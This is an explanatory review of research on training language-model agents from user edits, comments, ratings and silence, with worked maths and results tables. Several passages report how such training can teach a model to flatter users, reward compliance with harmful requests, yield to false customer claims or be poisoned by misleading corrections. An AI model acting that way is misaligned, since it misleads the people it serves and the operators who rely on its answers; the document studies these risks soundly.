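The two writing tasks come from an earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). It introduced CIPHER, a method that does not change the model's weights. After each substantial edit, the language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the description with a numerical representation of the task. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then changes little, CIPHER stores the merged description too, on the assumption that it was right.

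In the tests, GPT-4 played a user with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, over 200 rounds of summarising and 200 of writing emails. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods compared, and its descriptions resembled the hidden preferences. Users can also read and correct these descriptions. But the hidden preferences were only about style. In the shop, CIPHER might treat a corrected refund amount as too small a change to count and record the draft as a success.

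Later systems also keep notes, but developers can now compare them with methods that update the weights during use. OpenClaw-RL is one of these.

### OpenClaw-RL: a score and a hint

Wang and colleagues treat whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's reply, a failed test or an error message, as evidence about that action. A separate judge model reads the action and what followed, then scores the action +1, −1 or 0. If it scores the action several times, the majority score becomes the reward.

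The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't, so it yields only a score. The judge might turn the supervisor's message about the payment record into the hint "check the payment record before confirming a refund". The training program adds this hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the model is to write each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at each point in its reply. The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and training moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards the teacher's. Training combines this with ordinary reinforcement learning from the score, using a weighted sum.

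OpenClaw-RL has only one attempt at each task, so it cannot compare a group of attempts as GRPO does. It uses the score itself as the advantage instead, so a customer who is hard to please lowers the probability of whatever reply she receives.

A poor hint can make the teacher's predictions differ so much from the model's that training becomes unstable. To prevent this, OpenClaw-RL has the judge write three hints and keeps the one under which the teacher's likeliest tokens overlap most with the model's likeliest tokens. It also caps the change in log-probability that it counts for any one token. In the tests of personal agents, the cap was 1, which corresponds to a token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely.

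In those tests, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of grading, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" None of them stated their preference in the first message. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to satisfy the user in three consecutive sessions.

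| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slowest, probably because few reactions contained one, but adding hints to the score saved several sessions. The full method's advantage over notes depended on users sharing a model. When each user had a separate model, the averages were practically equal, and for the student, notes kept by Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions while the full method needed 19.2. So an operator with one supervisor may do as well with notes, although notes lengthen every prompt and the comparison may change when each task brings only one reaction. The tests used preferences that a simple program could check, so they don't show how quickly an agent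 would learn to check a payment record before promising a refund.

### Rereading an answer with the reply in view

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of *self-distillation* that uses neither a judge nor a hint. It relies on the fact that a language model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's next message.

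Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. The program shows the model the conversation again, adds o as a future message from the user, and tells the model to use it as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program goes through the old one and calculates how likely each token would have been with o in view. Write p_i for the probability that the model first gave to the i-th token, and p_i′ for the token's probability with o in view. Its advantage is

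$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the old answer's earlier tokens. The advantage is positive for tokens that the message makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Training then raises or lowers their probabilities in the original context, without the message. Unlike GRPO, the method needs only one attempt, and it can penalise one phrase while leaving the rest alone.

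In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Probability at first | Probability with the complaint in view | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

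The comma gets the large penalty because that is where the answer departs from the instruction. After the comma, "water" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint, so its penalty is smaller. After training, the model is more likely to stop after "YES". The small reward for "YES" is not evidence that water is wet, because the user complained only about the format.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 conversations in the *WildFeedback* dataset. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built that dataset by picking out conversations in which users reacted to an answer. The table gives each model's scores before and after training. AI judges scored the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

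| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

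The only clear loss was in mathematics and coding, where Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8, though the same model made the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably. Most of the Olmo gains are under one point and could be noise. The choice of conversations also mattered, since Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 in mathematics and coding when it trained on a random sample instead.

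Training Qwen3-4B only to reproduce the dataset's answers, which older models had written, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

The method also adapted quickly to individual simulated users. For a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the trained model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. The judge was told to consider only style and ignore correctness, so the results measure only how well the answers matched the user's preferred style.

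### Does the log-ratio follow what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that it does, under assumptions that they call idealised. They first assume that users tend to write whichever message is worth most to them, as in the formula for reward-rational choice. They then assume that the model updates its answer by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{after}}(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y) \cdot P(o \mid x, y)$$

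Here P_before(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y without the user's message in its context, P_after(y) is the probability with the message included, and P(o | x, y) is the probability that a user who received answer y would write message o. The log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might write, then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the answer's value to the user and Z is a normalising term.

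The second assumption gives the wrong result in the YES or NO example. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability of the answers that were likely to provoke it. Suppose 80% of users would complain about the long answer and 1% about a bare "YES", and the model was equally likely to write either. Given the complaint, the probability of the long answer rises from 50% to about 99%, so its advantage would be positive. In practice, the method penalises the long answer because the prompt tells the model to take the message as guidance, which differs from working out what caused it.

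Another difficulty is that Z varies from answer to answer. If an answer is equally valuable to the user whatever she writes next, r and log Z are equal and the advantage is zero, however large the value. The log-ratio therefore reflects only qualities that affect the next message. A customer who believes a false payment date will thank the agent for it, and her message provides no signal for lowering the date's probability. The case for the method therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theory.

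### When the answer was right

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a dishwasher after 14 months. The shop allows refunds for 12 months, so the agent correctly refuses. The customer replies, "That's wrong, I have two years." In self-distillation, the model rereads its refusal with the customer's message in view. If the message makes an apology more likely, the words of the refusal get negative advantages, and the next customer is more likely to get a refund that the shop doesn't owe. If the refund policy is in the prompt and the model still follows it, the probabilities barely change and the model learns little. Kleine Buening and colleagues found advantages close to zero when the next message had nothing to do with the answer, but they acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model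 interprets feedback.

OpenClaw-RL has the same weakness in its judge, which may misclassify the customer's claim as a correction and turn it into a hint. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

Praise can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, so rewarding every praised answer would encourage the model to comply with such requests. Ratings can similarly teach a model to flatter users.

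A true comment on a correct answer can also train a model away from that answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems and varied the feedback it was given when it reread its solutions. When the feedback was a correct reference solution, even fully correct work got negative advantages at almost every token, which means training made those tokens less likely, because the reference phrased its steps differently. Comments that called a step correct without repeating it had a similar effect. The best feedback copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty one. Training with it produced correct solutions 35.8% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the reference solution and 19.7% for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure is the best from several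 points in training, so the exact gaps are uncertain and the token-by-token pattern is more informative than the scores.

This pattern suggests that a supervisor's edits may be especially useful for self-distillation. Like the best feedback in that experiment, an edited draft keeps the acceptable wording and changes only the rest. A reply the supervisor wrote from scratch would be more like the reference solution, and could teach the agent to avoid wording that was fine.

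### Rewrites and user profiles at Meta

Wang et al. and Kleine Buening et al. score the answer that the user saw, whereas Jin et al. at Meta have the model rewrite that answer using the follow-up message. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. Their model also summarises each user's earlier conversations in a short profile, which is added to the prompt. For requests that drew no comment, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the profile, and training uses the best and worst as a pair.

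An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in conversations kept out of training. The starting model won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's comment, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with the comment. Training on rewrites therefore accounted for about 14 of the 20 points gained, and including the comments added about 6. On AlpacaEval, which involves no particular user, the comments added only half a point, from 34.7% to 35.2%. Human judges preferred the trained model to the starting model in 72.6% of comparisons, though this doesn't isolate the effect of the comments.

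The gains also depended heavily on a filter, which discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training improved the result by 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. This suggests, as Jin and colleagues conclude, that many raw comments are poor training material. But the filter also gives the reward model's score precedence over the user's correction, so a good correction is discarded if the rewrite scores below the original.

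### Are users' comments useful for training?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested the disputed value of learning from such comments by having GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn complaints about a weaker model's answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, once from scratch and once with the old answer and the complaint included. A reward model preferred the second version in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19% when it was given only the original request. The 19% is weak evidence against the comments, because the reward model couldn't credit an answer for meeting a need stated only in the complaint. The 48% is more troubling, because the answers written with the complaint did no better than fresh ones even when the reward model had the complaint too.

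Two smaller models then trained on such answers. The table shows the results for complaints from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on fresh answers to the same requests | Trained on answers that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
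| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.01 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. One explanation in the paper is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

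*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that the AI judges are at fault. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model's revisions fixed the problem the user had complained about in 89% of cases when the model had seen the user's comment and 70% when it hadn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when another AI judge compared the large model's two revisions, it preferred the one made without the comment in 55.4% of cases and the one made with it in 32.5%.

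The way of counting fixes favours revisions that used the user's comment. An automatic scorer checked whether each revision addressed the comment, and a revision written with the comment in view can do this by obeying it, even if the user was mistaken. If the dishwasher's owner says that she has two years, a revision that grants the refund addresses her comment, while one that explains the policy again may not. The scorer also checked for new errors, but it had no correct answer to compare against, and the paper calls the measure an approximation on real conversations.

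Human checks confirm that the scorer was less reliable on the real conversations. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real conversations, on 63 usable examples. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement in 60% of cases, a kappa of 0.24 means agreement in about 70%. Random errors by the scorer would make the measured gap between 89% and 70% smaller than the true gap, whereas a bias towards obedient revisions would make it larger. The kappa doesn't show which kind of error was more common, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

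The planted faults are better evidence because the comments on them were accurate by design, so addressing a comment meant fixing the fault. The large model succeeded in 95.6% of cases when the comment fully explained the remedy and in 86.3% when there was no comment. This shows that accurate comments help, but it doesn't measure how often real comments are accurate.

The AI judge is poor at detecting the benefit of a comment, though probably not as poor as its results on real conversations imply. The large model fixed most faults without the comment, and when both revisions work, the judge may reasonably prefer the one with the better style. Its errors are clearest when only the revision that used the comment fixed the fault. In such cases with planted faults, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time, chose the faulty one 39.0% of the time and called the rest ties. On real conversations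 it chose the supposedly correct revision only 34% of the time, but there the unreliable scorer had decided which revision was correct.

None of this is a reason to dismiss the losses on WildBench. The newer experiments revised single answers and trained no model, while the older ones measured how training on complaints affected answers to other people's requests. A comment that is useful in its own conversation can be harmful in others. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe to be made vegan after receiving it. The correction is right for that user, but a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to everyone. The newer paper used an AI filter to remove such comments before its main test, and the filter judged only 47.9% of the real comments relevant to anyone else who asked the same question. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of the filter's decisions.

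The shop could therefore use a comment immediately to fix the ticket it refers to, and keep it in that customer's notes if it reflects a personal preference. Before training the shared model on the comment, the shop should check whether it is true and whether it would improve answers for other customers.

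## Rare feedback and the meaning of silence

Most of the shop's 1,000 monthly tickets end without an edit, a comment or a rating. The shop could count these silent tickets as successes, as some vendors' billing rules do, or leave them out of training. It could also work out how likely a silent ticket is to be good. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires figures the shop doesn't have.

### How much a silent ticket reveals

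Suppose that customers complain about 20% of bad tickets and 1% of good ones. The 300 bad tickets then produce 60 complaints and 240 silences, and the 700 good tickets produce 7 complaints and 693 silences. Therefore

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{complaint}) = \frac{7}{7 + 60} \approx 10\%, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{693}{693 + 240} \approx 74\%$$

Before any reaction, a ticket had a 70% chance of being good. A complaint is strong evidence that a ticket was bad, but silence is only weak evidence that it was good, because silence follows 99% of good tickets and also 80% of bad ones. If the shop gave every silent ticket a reward of 1, it would reward 240 of its 300 bad tickets.

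The result depends heavily on how readily customers complain. If they complained about 80% of bad tickets, silence would raise the chance that a ticket was handled well to 92%. A restaurant whose freezer has failed will probably follow up on every unanswered question, while someone who bought a cheap cable may not bother. An agent that gives silence the same weight in both cases will overrate its work on cables. Silence can also mean that the complaint hasn't arrived yet.

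### Learning a person's habits

A supervisor who always praises good drafts tells the agent something when she doesn't praise one. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this idea into an observation model. A trainer watches an action and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. So

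$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is no evidence either way. If a trainer rewards freely but rarely punishes, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. The shop's customers, by contrast, never praise, so μ₊ = 1, and the complaint rates above correspond to μ₋ = 0.79 and ε of about 0.05.

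Loftin and colleagues studied people's feedback habits by asking them to train an on-screen dog to chase rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, people usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in 6 they responded mainly to mistakes. Some participants came from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. Paid participants recruited online mostly responded to both kinds of move. A developer therefore can't assume that habits measured in one setting will hold in another.

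Loftin and colleagues also built a learner, I-SABL, that infers the trainer's habits as it learns. It estimates how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong moves in situations where explicit feedback has already made the right move fairly clear, then uses those rates to interpret silence elsewhere. In a study where about three-quarters of sessions began with the reward-only habit, I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to learn a completely correct policy than a version that ignored silence. It was no faster at getting half or three-quarters of the policy right, presumably because it first needed enough explicit feedback to learn the habit.

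Treating silence as approval may also help a learner for reasons unrelated to what people mean by silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged moves in the game Pac-Man and stayed silent on 30% of them. The learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told the teachers that silence would count against a move. But the moves were already better than random ones, so labeling every move as approved also worked better than labeling every move as disapproved. Similarly, 74% of the shop's silent tickets are good mainly because 70% of all tickets are.

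An operator might tell staff to comment only on mistakes, so that silence has a clear meaning. When Cederborg and colleagues gave teachers a similar instruction, the data became less useful. On one of the two game boards, the learner scored 371 on average, compared with 413 when the teachers had no instruction about silence.

### Satisfaction and the inclination to react

How often customers react depends on the subject as well as the person. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot whose users sometimes copy an answer. People often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if she is both satisfied with it and inclined to react. This gives four groups, three of which can't be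 told apart by observation because none of them copies the answer.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to react | What the developer observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. For answer i, one estimates the probability s_i that the user was satisfied, and the other estimates the probability t_i that she was inclined to react. If she copied the answer, she was satisfied by assumption, so the method sets a weight w_i to 1. If she didn't, it sets w_i to the probability that she was satisfied anyway:

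$$w_i = \frac{s_i(1-t_i)}{1 - s_i t_i}$$

With s = 0.7 and t = 0.1, silence lowers the probability of satisfaction only from 70% to 68%. With t = 0.9, it lowers it to 19%. The first network then learns by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[w_i \log s_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-s_i)\big]$$

This is the usual objective for learning from yes-or-no labels, except that silence counts partly as a yes and partly as a no. The second network has a matching objective for t. The program computes the weights from the current estimates, holds them fixed while it improves both networks, then recomputes them.

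Wang and colleagues prove that the objective for s is unbiased, meaning its average equals that of the objective they would use if they knew who was satisfied. The proof assumes the weights are the true probabilities. But the method computes the weights from s and t, and it is still trying to learn s. The theorem therefore shows that the right answer is consistent with the objective, but not that training will find it.

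The objective also allows wrong estimates of user satisfaction. Suppose that users copy 9% of one kind of answer. This could happen if 90% are satisfied and 10% are inclined to react, or if 30% are satisfied and 30% are inclined to react. Under the first account, a silent answer has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.89. Averaging this with the copied answers, which have a weight of 1, gives 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.90, so the program keeps its estimate of 90%. Under the second account, a silent answer has a weight of 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.91, or about 0.23, and the average is 0.30, so the program keeps its estimate of 30%. Both accounts predict the same number of copies, so more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

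### What would separate them

The proof also assumes that satisfaction and inclination are independent once the request and the answer are known. This assumption justifies multiplying the two probabilities, but it doesn't determine either one, and it can be false. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) gives an example from search, where a good ranking system puts relevant items in visible places, so people are more likely to see them. In the shop, anger makes a customer both less satisfied and more likely to write.

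An assumption that does help is that some factor changes the inclination to react without changing satisfaction. Imagine that the shop puts a "this helped" button either beside the reply or at the bottom of the page, at random, and gets these rates of clicking:

| | Button beside the reply | Button at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 36% | 9% |
| Reply B | 12% | 3% |

If the button's position affects only customers' inclination to click, and affects it equally for both replies, then reply A satisfies three times as many customers as reply B. The satisfaction rates could be 90% and 30%, or 45% and 15% if customers are twice as inclined to click. GRPO works without the exact rates because it divides rewards by their spread, which cancels any common factor. But a manager needs the rates to judge whether the agent is good enough.

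*Identifiability Matters* (2023) shows when this kind of comparison is possible for clicks on search results. Items and positions have to form a connected network, where each item is linked to the positions it appeared in. If reply A always had the button beside it and reply B always had it at the bottom, nothing would link the two, and even the ratio would remain unknown. The developer would then have to collect data that link them or merge positions that seem similar enough.

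Another solution is to observe one of the two factors. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) does this for clicks with data on which items people looked at. The shop could record whether a customer opened a reply, but that wouldn't be enough, since many customers read a reply, like it and still don't click.

The tests of ImplicitRM left out most of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues took three data sets with explicit ratings and hid some of the ratings to simulate silence. Whether a satisfied user reacted was random and didn't depend on the topic, so the simulation lacked the difference between facts and conversation that motivated the method. ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the true labels on a safety data set, compared with 55% for a model that treated silence as dissatisfaction and 75% for the best of the other methods. On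 HelpSteer, a helpfulness data set, the figures were 31%, 12% and 28%. These results are good evidence against treating silence as dissatisfaction, but much weaker evidence that ImplicitRM can learn who tends to stay silent.

### Many complaints and little praise

A developer can also ignore silence and learn only from the reactions users give. Most of these are negative. In WildFeedback, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, GPT-4 labelled 11.96% of 88,920 conversations as dissatisfied and 5.04% as satisfied. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method built for this imbalance.

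DRIFT needs pairs of answers, one to encourage and one to discourage. The discouraged answer, y⁻, is a real reply that a user complained about. The encouraged answer, y⁺, is a new one that the model writes after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training increases the margin

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

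where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy. Methods that let the model write both answers have a known problem: as the model improves, the two become alike and the comparison teaches it little. Keeping the real failure as y⁻ preserves the contrast.

The experiments compared DRIFT with SPIN, which encourages replies that satisfied users and discourages the model's own, and with IterDPO, which uses the model's own answers as both the encouraged and the discouraged replies. All the models first trained on 491 conversations in which a revised answer had turned dissatisfaction into satisfaction. The table gives WildBench scores after two further rounds of training on about 4,000 examples.

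| Training | Encouraged answer | Discouraged answer | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| First stage only | Revised reply | Original reply | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| SPIN | Real reply that satisfied a user | Model's own | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| IterDPO | Model's own, with the complaint in view | Model's own, without it | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | Model's own, with the complaint in view | Real reply that drew a complaint | 51.1 | 57.6 |

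SPIN's collapse doesn't prove that praise is useless, because the praised replies came from older models, and imitating older replies from the same collection also did great damage in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments. DRIFT's gains on this test are modest but consistent. Its gains on AlpacaEval are harder to attribute to complaints. With all the complaints, the 7B model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the first stage alone had brought it to 42.7%. After correcting for answer length, DRIFT raised the first stage's win rate only from 42.1% to 42.7%.

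Nobody checks that the new answer is better than the old one. When a customer complains about a correct refusal, DRIFT would train the model toward whatever it writes to please her. The method also learns nothing from the 240 bad tickets that drew no complaint, so if cable buyers never complain, the training data won't include their problems.

### Repairing the record with an audit sample

The shop can find out about silent tickets by having somebody review a few. An *audit sample* is a set of items that the operator chooses at random for careful checking, whatever the other signals suggest. The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the operator knows them and none is zero. If p_i is the chance that ticket i enters the sample and q_i is 1 for a good ticket and 0 for a bad one, the shop can estimate the share of good tickets by

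$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Each ticket adds q_i/p_i with probability p_i and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly q_i. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. A reviewed ticket that had a one-in-ten chance of selection represents itself and about nine others that nobody read.

Suppose the shop reviews all 67 complaints and a random 93 of the 933 silent tickets. On average, 7 of the complaints and 69 of the silent tickets are good. The unweighted share is 76 out of 160, or 48%, which is far too low because complaints are overrepresented. Weighting each complaint by 1 and each silent ticket by about 10 gives an estimate of 7 + 692 = 699 good tickets, or 70%. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

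The shop can use the same reviews to estimate how often customers complain about bad tickets. About 24 of the 93 silent tickets are bad, and with their weights they stand for 240. Adding the 60 justified complaints gives 300 bad tickets, of which customers complained about 20%. The audit therefore provides estimates of the figures assumed in the silence calculation, separately for freezers and cables if the shop reviews enough of each. It also settles the choice between 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3. For training, the shop can give each reviewed ticket the same weight in the objective as it has in this estimate.

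Small chances of selection make the estimate unstable. If the shop reviewed 1% of silent tickets, each would stand for 100, and one unusual ticket would move the estimate by 10 points. A cheap score for every ticket, such as an AI judge's, reduces this problem. If m_i is that score, the shop can use

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{q_i - m_i}{p_i}\right]$$

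If the AI judge approves 850 of the 1,000 tickets, and in a random tenth of the tickets it approves 15 more than the human reviewer, the correction is 15 × 10 = 150, which lowers the estimate to 700. The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, but it varies less when the judge is good.

Inverse weighting is less dependable when the developer has to estimate the chance that each case gets feedback. One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with ImplicitRM weighted reactions this way, using an estimate of the chance that a user would react. On HelpSteer it explained only 6% of the variation, half as much as treating silence as dissatisfaction. An operator who draws an audit sample sets each ticket's chance of selection, so there is no need to estimate it. But weighting can't account for cases that had no chance of selection, such as complaints made by telephone,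 and it doesn't correct a reviewer's mistakes.

### When only action reveals the outcome

Auditors can judge what the agent did, but they often can't tell what would have happened if it had done something else. The theory of *partial monitoring* covers this situation. In each round, the learner chooses an action and receives a signal, which may not reveal the action's loss. Theorists measure the learner's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss from the best single action repeated every round, and ask how quickly regret must grow with the number of rounds, T.

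Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that her dishwasher won't drain. The agent can send her a new pump or refer her to the manufacturer. If it sends the pump, her next message shows whether that solved the problem, but if it refers her, the shop never learns whether a pump would have worked. Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because a taster finds out only about the apples she bites.

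Suppose posting a pump is worthwhile if it works more than half the time, and it actually works 60% of the time. An agent that gives up when at least two of its first three pumps fail will give up with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. It then can't discover its mistake, because it no longer sees any results. An agent that wrongly favours pumps will keep seeing them fail, so it can correct itself. The agent should therefore keep posting some pumps even when the evidence is against them, and more often while it has little evidence. With a good rule for when to post them, regret over T tickets grows only in proportion to √T, so the average regret per ticket shrinks towards zero.

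Learning is slower when the informative action is never the best one, as with an audit that costs money and doesn't help the customer. Suppose that each audit costs c. After m audits, the error in the shop's estimate is roughly 1/√m, so acting on the estimate for T tickets costs up to about T/√m. The total is

$$c\,m + \frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}$$

which is smallest when m = (T/2c)^{2/3}. Regret then grows in proportion to T^{2/3}. A shop with eight times as many tickets needs only about four times as many audits, provided that the work stays the same.

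In the worst case, no available signal separates a good action from a bad one. If people react the same way to a true payment date and an invented one, and nobody checks either, the agent may not learn to prefer the true one, however many tickets it handles. Its regret can then grow in proportion to T, the number of tickets.

### More attempts from one judgement

Since judgements are scarce, how much an agent can learn from each one also matters. Tan and colleagues study this with a test called DEAL, which has a sequence of 2,000 office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet from company files, and another of 1,800 research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code. The agent does each task once, and a simulated user scores the work between 0 and 1 and writes a comment before the next task. Another 200 tasks of each type test what the agent has learned.

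Training on the single attempt has an obvious limit. A low score shows that the attempt was poor, but the agent may never have tried anything better. *Self-Rewarded Exploration* (SRE) lets it try again in private:

1. Before the agent starts, the program saves a copy of the workspace.
2. After the user's judgement, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies, without seeing the feedback.
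3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the delivered work and the user's feedback, and writes a list of criteria.
4. The frozen model scores each new attempt against the criteria three times, and the program takes the median.
5. GRPO compares the seven scores and updates the agent.

This comparison excludes the user's score because the model scores more generously than the user. In a check on 100 research tasks, 54 of the delivered attempts deserved a clearly positive advantage, but mixing the two kinds of score would have given 29 of those 54 a negative one.

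The seven attempts help only if the model's scores are accurate enough to pick out the better ones. Tan and colleagues write each score as R + b + e, where R is the attempt's true score, b is a bias shared by all attempts at the task, and e is an error no larger than ε in either direction. Suppose that attempt a gets the highest score although attempt a* is really the best. Then R(a) + e(a) is at least R(a*) + e(a*), because b cancels, so a is at most 2ε worse than a*. Choosing among K attempts is therefore sure to beat making one attempt, on average, when

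$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le K} R_k\Big] - \mathbb{E}[R_1] > 2\varepsilon$$

The left side is the gain from exploration. On the 100 research tasks, attempts averaged 29.9 points out of 100 and the best of seven averaged 60.1, a gain of about 30. The attempt the model scored highest averaged 50.2, so scoring errors reduced the gain by about 10 points, to about 20. When the model wrote its criteria without the user's feedback, the attempt it chose averaged only 44.1. The condition is conservative because ε is the largest possible error, not the typical one. It also applies to choosing one attempt, whereas GRPO learns from all seven.

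The next table compares SRE to training on the single attempt and to two methods that do not change the model's weights. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases, and EvoSkill writes reusable procedures. The agent was Gemma4-E4B, a small model.

| Method | Research: gain while working | Research: new tasks | Office: gain while working | Office: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
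| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Single attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

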